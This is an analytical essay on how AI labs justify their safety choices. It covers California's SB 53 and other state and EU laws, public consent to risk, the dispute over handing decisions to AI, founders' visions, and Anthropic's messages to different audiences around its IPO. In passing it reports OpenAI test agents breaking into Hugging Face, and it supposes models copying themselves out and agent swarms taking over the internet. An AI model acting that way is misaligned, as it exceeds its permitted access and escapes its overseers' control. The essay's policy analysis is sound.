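Labs also invite outsiders to test their models. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's testing institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since backed independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Outside testing improves the evidence, but it becomes a civic check only if the tester answers to the public and the lab can't end the arrangement when it dislikes the results.

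Public consultation has been rarer and more limited. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on those principles. The participants did influence that model. But Anthropic asked them how a chatbot should behave, which is much easier to let the public decide than whether to build a dangerous one. It also remained free to ignore their answers.

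A lab makes a stronger civic claim when it supports a law that would bind it, because it could not later drop the law on its own. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, among the opponents. Anthropic's support was a weak signal of commitment, because SB 53 mostly required it to continue what it was already doing and held its competitors to the same practices. Lobbying records can show whether a lab that backs a mild law also works against stricter ones.

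### From promise to legal duty

California's legislators no longer wanted to rely on promises. In *California SB 53* (2025), they found that the major developers had already made it normal to publish frameworks, but that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public.

The law's main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons. When they release a new model above the computing threshold, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders were involved.

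Other information goes only to the state. Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public can't obtain these documents under the state's records law, though from 2027 the office will publish anonymised figures on incidents.

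The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks these rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework, and each carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. An earlier draft set the maximum penalty at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, according to the committee's analysis. Legislators removed both provisions, along with others, to address opponents' concerns.

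SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding but lets the company write them. A company that commits to pausing under stated conditions risks a fine if it doesn't pause, while one that says it "may consider" pausing risks no fine for continuing. The law could therefore encourage vaguer frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The rule against materially false or misleading statements is harder to avoid through careful drafting, although it exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

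New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers above the same revenue limit will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can report that a company isn't following its framework before anything goes wrong, whereas California may learn of it only after an incident or from a whistleblower.

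The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power but requires less public disclosure. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic (very large-scale) risks can comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) contrasts these disclosures to regulators with California's public reports. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

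California's law lets the public read a lab's reasons, but no California official can reject them for being weak. EU law lets officials in Brussels act on weak reasons, though European citizens may never see them. Citizens need both the information and someone with the power to act on it, and neither law fully provides both.

### Whether a company can accept a risk for other people

The main civic challenge to the labs is an argument about consent:

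1. People exposed to a serious risk should have a say in whether to take it.
2. A private company's policy gives them no say.
3. So the company can't justify the risk on their behalf.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that nobody may accept a serious risk on other people's behalf without some authority from them. Most of us already believe this in ordinary life. For example, a neighbour who bets your savings on a horse without your permission has wronged you, even if the horse wins.

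If people should have a say in the risks they face, that has to mean a part in making the rules, because nobody could drive a car if everyone exposed to a risk could veto it. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking each one, but pedestrians can vote for the people who set speed limits. Even a part in making the rules is a demanding standard for AI, because an epidemic started with AI's help would spread far beyond California, and people in Kenya can't vote there.

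Critics object, with good reason, that company policies give the public no say. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on the scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who studied companies that set labour and environmental standards. They found that firms lack independence and don't generally represent anyone "beyond their economic stakeholders". Such firms may lack legitimacy "even if they are sincere about self-regulation", so the objection applies even to a well-intentioned lab.

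Users' agreement to a lab's terms doesn't solve the problem, since they can't consent on their neighbours' behalf. Ericson, Carli and colleagues object in *AI Policy for Whom?* that current AI policy treats citizens as "isolated users rather than members of a political community". They also propose an explicitly anti-capitalist policy, but one can accept their point about consent without accepting that policy, since a state-owned lab that answered to no parliament would face the same objection.

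Labs reply that legislatures move slowly, and the record supports them. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024, a less strict one, SB 53, became law a year later, and the first Illinois audits are due in 2028. By September 2026, OpenAI had already rated a model Critical for hacking. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects governments to write much of their AI policy "in a state of crisis", as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Some scholars cited in the Knight essay also think leaving risk management to companies is the only realistic option, because they have the expertise and the money.

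A slow legislature justifies only temporary private rules. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without his consent if waiting would kill him, but she has to ask about further treatment once he wakes. A lab should likewise treat its policy as a stopgap and help lawmakers replace it. The excuse is much weaker for companies whose own trade groups helped slow or narrow the laws.

Another reply is that a lab that abstained would leave the field to others. In November 2026, OpenAI argued for shared rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind, and said that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If less careful companies would take a lab's place, everyone may be safer if it stays in the race. That would be a good reason to continue, but it still wouldn't give the public a say.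 Every lab can also make the same argument about the others, so it is more persuasive as a case for one rule that binds them all, which is how OpenAI used it.

The consent argument shows that the public should help make the rules for both releasing and withholding models, since either can harm people who had no say. Withholding a model can harm patients who would have benefited from a drug it could have helped design, for example. The argument doesn't show that releasing a model is wrong, though some critics want it to, because a company without authority to speak for the public may still make the right decision.

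### Two hard examples

Suppose a lab's unreleased model finds a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use. Other models will probably find the flaw within weeks. The lab can give the model to the programmers who maintain the software, at the risk that someone steals or misuses the model, or it can wait and leave the hospitals exposed. A public vote would take too long and would tell attackers about the flaw. Situations like this now occur. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes an urgent effort in October 2026 to fix flaws that frontier models had found in the core infrastructure of the internet.

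The lab can justify helping the programmers without anyone's consent to that particular decision, provided the public helped set the procedure. A law could require the lab to inform a government agency at once, limit access to named maintainers, and publish its reasons after they fix the flaw. Citizens would then have agreed to the way the lab decides, much as they let fire brigades break down doors. Without such a law, the lab should probably still act, but it would lack that agreement and have to rely on the surgeon's excuse.

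In the other example, which is less favourable to the labs, OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face in July 2026, exposing the public to a model the company had not released. SB 53 covers risks from internal use, but the companies' summaries of those risks are confidential. The law also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A similar break-in that hurt nobody would probably not have to be reported under that heading, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

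Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a lab's weaknesses would help attackers. But people can't have a say in a risk they don't know about. Legislatures deal with the same problem in intelligence work by letting a small committee of elected members see secret material and question officials. A similar committee for AI could represent the public without publishing the details. California's confidential reports to an emergency office are a step towards this, though they don't guarantee elected representatives any access.

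### Staying ahead of China

Some labs and politicians argue that democracies must build the most capable AI before authoritarian countries do, especially China. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, consider AI through "commercial, national, and human" lenses and say countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. In February 2026, Amodei said fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deploy them first (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

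The argument rests on a genuine common good, since national defence protects all citizens, including those who pay no tax and dislike the army. If an elected government decides the country needs a system, and a lab builds it under laws the government can enforce, the lab can justify its work to that country's citizens on civic grounds.

A lab has no civic justification when it decides for itself how much danger at home is worth accepting for an advantage abroad, then uses that judgement to defend its own release or resist regulation. Nobody elected it to make that decision. One test of a lab's sincerity is whether it would also obey a democratic government that told it to slow down. If it would accept only an instruction to go faster, it is appealing to competition with a rival, which is closer to market worth.

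Even a government's decision leaves out people in the rival country. In Boltanski and Thévenot's theory, a kind of worth has to respect everyone's common humanity, and an accident in an AI race would also harm over a billion Chinese people. Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* that escalating tension with China may add to existential risk as much as reduce it, and that talk of catastrophe and a cold war hides this trade-off. Whether a lead makes a country safe or makes its rival hurry is an empirical question, and a lab that treats the answer as obvious skips the part of the argument that citizens most need to debate.

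A lab can therefore use the civic argument to justify obeying democratic decisions about defence, but not to justify exempting itself from them.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In autumn 2026 AI leaders began to argue about whether people should continue to make the important decisions. In an October lecture at Harvard, Ball attacked what he called the "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over running society. He said people accept this "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they think it good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reported a conversation with an employee of a large lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule. The employee didn't prefer that outcome, but thought it better than everyone dying.

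On 25 November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She traced this view partly to Amodei, who had told the *New York Times* in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Rivals rejected any handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with one.

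Supporters of handing decisions to AI usually give an industrial reason. If an AI system demonstrably prevents more deaths than any person could, they think it irrational or even unethical to refuse it control. They compare this to replacing human drivers with safer self-driving cars. Opponents can accept that the system would save more lives and still argue that performance is the wrong test for deciding who should govern. In Boltanski and Thévenot's terms, this is a challenge to the test.

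Amodei answered the same day and took the opponents' side. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and compared the question to old arguments for autocracy. This is an unusually clear statement from a lab's chief executive that civic worth outranks industrial worth in government.

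Amodei distinguished governing from completing a task. He called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He had mixed views on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, and thought it would save many lives in some cases. He also accepted that society might have to limit AI's role in building its successors and slow some uses to give workers time to adapt.

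The distinction between delegating a task and delegating government works well for driving but less well elsewhere. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system decide which patients get the last intensive care beds. The system completes a task, but it also decides who is more likely to live. People are still governing if doctors and lawmakers set the criteria, patients can appeal and the hospital can switch the system off. But if people let the system choose the criteria because its past choices saved more lives, they have handed over part of government without voting to do so.

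Amodei's remark about life-critical cases is compatible with his answer if he meant tasks such as driving. The AI-run economy in his essay is harder to reconcile with it, because deciding how to distribute resources is a large part of governing, although he presented it as only one possibility and said it could be derived from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the subject. Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

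*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. His criticism of the slogans was fair, since Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month while both companies were building systems that do more and more work without people. But the accusation also applies to Anthropic unless it can show which decisions its products leave to people and who could enforce that limit.

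On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, and asked labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

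Engineers can't use perplexity measurements to decide how much smarter than people an AI system ought to be. Altman and Brockman agreed that society must decide this, but they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

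## Inspired worth: safety as the mission of founders

People who start AI labs often say they saw early that AI would change the world, felt they had to help it go well, and founded a company to do so. No test, sale or vote could supply this reason. They appeal to inspired worth when they offer their own vision or conscience as the justification, whether or not anyone else recognises it.

Boltanski and Thévenot drew the idea of inspired worth from St Augustine's writings on grace, in which it comes directly from an outside source to a person prepared by asceticism. A founder can claim inspired worth without mentioning God. Critics can reply that the founder has betrayed the vision or only ever wanted applause.

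Few company mission statements are inspired in this sense. Aiming to benefit humanity is a civic aim because it appeals to the general interest. The claim becomes inspired when the founders decide from their own conviction what would benefit humanity and who should bring it about. On that basis, the statements below are at least partly inspired, though this is an interpretation of their wording.

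### What the founders say they see

Fortune (2026) traced OpenAI's mission through its official filings. In 2016 the organisation wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has to act in someone else's interest. Trustees usually get their position from a will or a court, but OpenAI's founders gave themselves this duty, and humanity can't dismiss the organisation.

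In the Charter, OpenAI also explained why people who worried about AI should build it. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI thought that it could influence AGI's effect on society only from "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and that campaigning for safety would not be enough.

In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) imagines flourishing on a scale that is now hard to picture, with much of what people have dreamed about in science fiction coming true. He admits that some of OpenAI's behaviour looks "weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing while its revenue is relatively small. He explains this behaviour by a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". An investor would want a forecast of demand. A bad quarter could prove that forecast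 wrong, but could hardly refute a belief about the future of humanity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed that the principles also serve as a rationale for the company's more unconventional business moves.

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He has mostly described AGI as a tool for science. Part of this vision has passed an industrial test. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which other scientists can check against laboratory measurements, and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024. The goal of solving everything else is too broad to test this way.

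The most openly inspired passage is in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay from January 2026 about AI's dangers. He recalls that writing his earlier, hopeful essay felt like giving form to "surpassingly beautiful music" that had been echoing in his head for years. He wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for. But he also warns against discussing AI risk in a "quasi-religious way", and thinks prophecies of salvation are as unhelpful as prophecies of doom. He seems to want people to draw motivation from inspiration but base their beliefs on evidence.

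Anthropic's official reasons are cooler in tone. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept that the company is in a "peculiar position", since it builds a technology it considers potentially one of the most dangerous in history. They call this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, they would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to others. "Calculated" sounds industrial, but they give no odds. The bet also succeeds only if Anthropic's people are more careful than those who would replace them, and readers have little evidence of this beyond Anthropic's opinion of itself.

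### Predictions of transformation and extinction

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The request is civic because it concerns what everyone should work on, but the underlying prediction that AI could cause extinction is harder to classify.

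Someone who predicts extinction may be estimating its probability or describing a decisive moment in human history, and Amodei does both in one essay. It makes sense to ask how someone estimated a probability and whether their earlier estimates were any good, but asking for a method misses the point when they are describing a decisive moment.

| Amodei's words | Kind of worth | What would count against them |
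|---|---|---|
| A "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities | Industrial | Test results that level off |
| Misalignment has "a measurable probability" | Industrial | A better estimate |
| "I can feel the pace of progress" | Inspired | Very little, since he is reporting a feeling |
| A "rite of passage" that "will test who we are as a species" | Inspired | Nothing that anyone could measure |

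Near the beginning, he writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". Later he rejects the view that first principles show AI systems will inevitably, or even probably, turn on people. He still thinks the risk is real and has a measurable probability, but he doesn't give a number there or explain how to measure it. By the end, he is saying that humanity's survival depends on "our spirit and our soul".

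Putting a number on the risk wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose an executive puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the sceptic will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the executive 75%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should then give the sceptic only a 57% chance of being right. The executive can also argue that the warning led people to take precautions that prevented a catastrophe. If a catastrophe does happen, it may leave nobody alive to compare the forecasts.

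Forecasts of earlier steps are much more informative. Suppose the executive and the sceptic also forecast five warning signs, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer. The executive gives each a 70% chance, the sceptic gives each 20%, and four of the five occur. If the signs are independent, that result is about 56 times more likely under the executive's forecasts than the sceptic's (3.5⁴ × 0.375). The executive evidently understands the technology better. It is still uncertain whether the warning signs lead to a catastrophe, but people now have a reason to take the executive's opinion on that seriously.

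Amodei makes some testable predictions. He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and to overtake people at nearly everything within a few years if current trends continue. Researchers who classify such an essay should therefore code each prediction separately. If they give the whole essay a single code, they will either treat evidence for the job forecast as support for the rite-of-passage claim, or dismiss the job forecast as prophecy.

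### Three stories with one turning point

Visions of a decisive moment are common in arguments about AI, even among people who agree on little else. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compared manifestos by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on present harms such as bias and exploited labour. For each manifesto, they asked what future it described, whose values it favoured, what role it gave to science, and how much people could still change.

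The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as largely fixed unless people make one radical change. For the institute, that change is a worldwide means of halting AI development. For Andreessen it is innovation without regulation, and for DAIR it is pressure from the communities that technology harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this "critical juncture logic" and think it makes other policies look pointless before anyone has tried them.

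The finding rests on one text from each camp and none from a lab, so it may not extend to lab founders. But it suggests what to look for in their writing. Amodei writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, and he leaves open whether people survive it. Altman sounded more certain in a 2025 essay quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*. "We are past the event horizon," he wrote, borrowing the term for the edge of a black hole, from which nothing returns. In his 2026 principles he describes two possible futures, one in which a few companies hold the power of superintelligence and one in which people in general do. As The Decoder pointed out, he leaves out a future with many competing providers.

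Neither founder gives much attention to the option DAIR defends, which is to refuse to build a harmful system even when it is technically possible. If the technology is certain to arrive, a founder only has to show that they would handle it better than someone else, which is much easier than showing that anyone should build it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev would treat catastrophic scenarios as hypotheses to test and debate, and revise policy as evidence comes in. They consider the objection that people may get no second chance after an AI catastrophe, and answer that nuclear regulators combined long-term estimates of risk with lessons from accidents such as Three Mile Island, and that most AI failures so far have also been visible and correctable. They leave open whether the comparison holds. The comparison seems reasonable for dangers that produce near misses, as when OpenAI's agents broke into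 Hugging Face. If a danger gives no warning, a regulator would have to act on somebody's judgement, which makes the founders' visions hard to ignore.

### What founders gave up and what they gained

No measurement can confirm a vision in advance, but other people can see what the visionary has given up for it. In the theory of worth, a high rank always requires a sacrifice. Thévenot describes one form of sacrifice in his work on "investment", a commitment that gives other people a guarantee. Those who make this commitment give up the other ways they could have dealt with people.

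By this standard, the most impressive sentence in OpenAI's Charter is its promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. A company that kept this promise would give up its own attempt to build AGI first and let someone else fulfil the vision.

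Altman doesn't repeat the promise in the 2026 principles. He makes a much looser commitment, saying he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promises to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but doesn't explain why the earlier promise is missing. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and described his new answer as giving everyone access to AI. Wider access may be good, but a company that sells access doesn't sacrifice anything by providing more of it.

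Founders can also offer a sacrifice that falls mainly on others. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the company could cancel its obligations to shareholders if safety required it. The shareholders would have borne most of the cost, though they presumably knew of this possibility when they invested.

Anthropic's founders took a real risk when they left their jobs at OpenAI to start a company that might have failed, and it paid off enormously. Amodei reports that all the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year. A founder whose shares went from $1 billion to $6 billion in that time could give away 80%, or $4.8 billion, and still have $1.2 billion. The gift would be generous by almost any standard, but the founder wouldn't be poorer for having followed the vision.

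Amodei thinks people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only the wealth. Critics who object that a few people are deciding everyone's future care more about the power, and donors who choose the charities even gain some influence. Hassabis and his co-founders gave up some control when they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, in return for money and far more computing power than they could have bought alone. Losing time to competitors would hurt a lab more than most gifts of money would, and Amodei has since argued for slowing down in his essays on pacing.

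Inspired people are also supposed to hold to their vision when others disapprove. Amodei says Anthropic has done this, taking the same cautious line on AI risk whether or not the subject was politically popular. People told him that supporting regulation could bring the company unfavourable treatment, and he answers by pointing to the sixfold rise in its valuation. That should reassure investors, but it weakens his claim to inspired worth, because it suggests that following his conscience cost the company little. Quartz made a similar point, describing his warning as coming "from a podium built out of venture capital".

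### Trusting the person

People who can't check a vision for themselves tend to ask who is describing it. Amodei invites that question when he writes that those closest to the technology must tell the truth about it, "which I have always tried to do". This appeals to domestic worth, since he is giving his word, and someone who knows him well has better grounds for accepting it than a stranger. OpenAI's 2026 principles are more personal than the Charter. They carry Altman's name, and TechRadar said they read like "something of a personal mission statement".

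Fame brings a safety argument more readers. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought that Amodei was writing for people who know the basics and are "willing to listen given the source". An unknown researcher with the same arguments would have had far fewer readers. This doesn't make the arguments worse, and a famous person who draws attention to a neglected danger does something useful. But treating recognition in one field as evidence in another is a shift of worth, like a teacher giving marks for an elegant jacket. Hassabis's Nobel Prize, for example, is a good reason to believe him about proteins, but it doesn't support his expectations about society after AGI.

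Anthropic has explained, in writing about Claude, why conviction is a poor substitute for outside checks. Askell and colleagues want Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when it is confident in its reasoning. Training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken views or harmful values, and people need to be able to notice and correct them. Founders can be wrong in the same way. Years of work among like-minded people, and a large fortune that depends on their shared outlook, could distort founders' judgement without their noticing. We understand people better than AI models, and we can examine founders' long records. That may justify giving founders more freedom than Claude, but their confidence doesn't justify exempting them from oversight.

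### Seeing a danger first

Outsiders object that they can't check what a founder claims to see. The usual reply is that someone always sees a new danger first, and it will probably be someone who works on the technology. Amodei argues that people who don't build AI systems every day badly misjudge how often neat theoretical stories about those systems turn out to be wrong. If society waited until everyone could see the danger, it might wait too long.

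The reply is partly right, as the early history of nuclear energy shows. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He was convinced it could lead to bombs years before he knew of an element that would sustain the reaction. Ignoring Szilard for lack of evidence would have been a mistake, but so would trusting Rutherford because he was the leading expert on the nucleus.

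Experience in AI labs has also misled people into being too fearful. Altman recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, because it didn't know how the model would affect society. He now calls that "a misplaced worry". OpenAI's staff knew the model better than anyone else, but this didn't help them much in predicting what the public would do with it.

Closeness to a technology therefore gives insiders a reason to share what they have seen, and others a good reason to listen early. In 1939, after chemists in Berlin had split uranium, Szilard helped run an experiment showing that the splitting atoms release neutrons, as a chain reaction requires. Other physicists no longer had to rely on his intuition. A lab founder who senses danger can do something similar by publishing the observations behind the worry and saying in advance which results would dispel it.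 Amodei accepts this in a footnote, writing that an honest search for evidence of danger must also allow for the finding that the danger is absent.

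## Whether labs tell different audiences different things

Anthropic has described the danger of an AI catastrophe differently to engineers, to readers of its chief executive's essays and to prospective investors. Some differences of this kind are harmless, though critics of AI companies often treat them as proof that a company is dishonest. Showing that a difference is serious takes more than comparing two quotations.

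### Emphasis, omission and contradiction

A woman selling a house might talk to a family about the garden and to a landlord about the rent. She has changed her emphasis, and neither has a complaint, because both would get the same answer to the same question. If she doesn't mention the damp in the cellar, she has left something out. If she tells the family that the roof is new and her insurer that it is 30 years old, she has contradicted herself, and one of them is relying on something false.

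To show a change of emphasis, critics only need to find the same claims in both documents, given different amounts of space or put in a different order. An omission is harder to show, because critics need the whole document, evidence that the company knew the missing fact at the time, and a reason to think the audience needed it. To show a contradiction, they have to describe a situation in which the two statements can't both be true, or in which the company can't keep both promises. They also have to check the dates, because a company that says the opposite two years later may have changed its mind.

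A gap between a lab's words and its actions is different from giving different audiences different messages. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that within one fortnight in June both labs warned about the speed of AI development, released new models and filed confidentially to go public. One can fairly object to that, but the warnings and the news of the filings were both public, so neither company was telling investors one thing and everybody else another.

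### Four descriptions of catastrophe

The table compares the main passages on catastrophe in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in the prospectus, and in Amodei's remarks at the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November, the first day of trading.

| Passage | Grammar | Stated probability | Who acts | What Anthropic promises |
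|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, July | Conditions: what a model could help someone do | None | People with stated skills and money; Anthropic's staff | Safeguards at each threshold, with stricter ones only recommended to the industry |
| Essay, September | First person: "it's my worry" | None, but a period of 6–12 months | Swarms of AI agents; companies and governments | Outside evaluators now; limits on progress only together with others |
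| Prospectus, October | "Could" and "may", often with nobody named | None | AI systems and "bad actors" | "No assurance" that safeguards will be adequate |
| First day of trading, November | "We will" | None | Anthropic | To take as long as necessary, whatever the pressure |

The framework and the essay both make clear who does what. In the framework, someone with basic technical training makes a known weapon. In the essay, a swarm of AI agents, similar to those that broke into Hugging Face but more capable, takes over the internet. Amodei worries that this could be possible within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

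The prospectus less often identifies who would do the things it warns about. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a warning about systems that are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". The warning doesn't name who would allow that autonomy, though the obvious candidate is the company running the system. Anthropic often appears as a victim instead. For example, it warns that a serious accident with any lab's AI could bring a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt its business.

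The founders' letter in the same prospectus sounds quite different from the risk section. The founders write that AI is a way to harness cognition itself, and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Investors received both, so the risk section's flat style has more to do with the type of document than with the audience.

None of the four passages gives a percentage. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing humans within a decade above 10%. "Could" is consistent with those estimates, but also with a chance of one in a million. The passages omit this information, but not only for investors. Engineers reading the framework's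 thresholds don't get a percentage either, and investors could find the estimates in a newspaper.

The estimate of 10% to 25% by Anthropic's chief executive may also matter less to investors than it first appears. If everyone dies, Anthropic's shares will be worthless, but so will any other investment. The estimate should interest investors mainly for what it implies about smaller disasters and about what governments will do if they come to share his view.

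The four passages differ most in what Anthropic promises. In the essay, Amodei commits the company to taking only one step on its own, bringing in embedded evaluators. Limits on the speed of progress would depend on other companies and governments. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus. Yet NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying on the first day of trading, without any such condition, that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems". He said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that the systems were safe and would stay under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure.

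The framework and the first-day pledge appear to contradict each other, but Anthropic could honour both even if a competitor released a powerful model while Anthropic still had doubts about its own. The framework would let Anthropic release its model with weaker protection than it recommends for the whole industry, whereas the pledge would make it wait. But the framework only permits the release, so Anthropic could comply with both by waiting. It would break the pledge if it released the model anyway and cited the framework as its excuse.

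The statement that there is "no assurance" about safeguards is also compatible with the pledge. A pilot can refuse to take off until she is confident in the aircraft and still be unable to guarantee a safe landing.

The pledge is looser than it sounds, however, because Anthropic decides how much time is necessary and how much confidence is enough. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) describes a television interview the same day in which Amodei compared the industry's earlier progress to driving at 60 miles an hour. He said it could now go at 200, and that Anthropic had in effect suggested driving at 90, which is still 50% faster than before. Somebody who heard only the pledge might not have guessed that, although Amodei had also written in September that progress would still seem fast. I'd call this a rather large change of emphasis.

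Amodei made his safety pledge the day after Anthropic set the offering price at $83, so people who bought shares in the offering had the prospectus but not the pledge. Those who bought on the exchange could have known about both, but they paid more, since the first trade was at $111.50, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026).

Judging by the wording, the framework appeals mainly to industrial worth and the prospectus's risk section to market worth, but the essay is more mixed. "Society must have a say in how this technology is used" is a civic appeal, while Amodei explains a personal calling by describing his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Singh (2026) reports in *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* that he spoke about his father again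 at the Nasdaq. Investors therefore heard a reason unrelated to earnings, which counts against the idea that he gives each audience only the kind of reason that suits it.

### Muted or unusually frank

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in its prospectus. He complains that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats most alignment problems as prosaic. Nolan, writing for Fortune, called the same document "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company preparing to go public.

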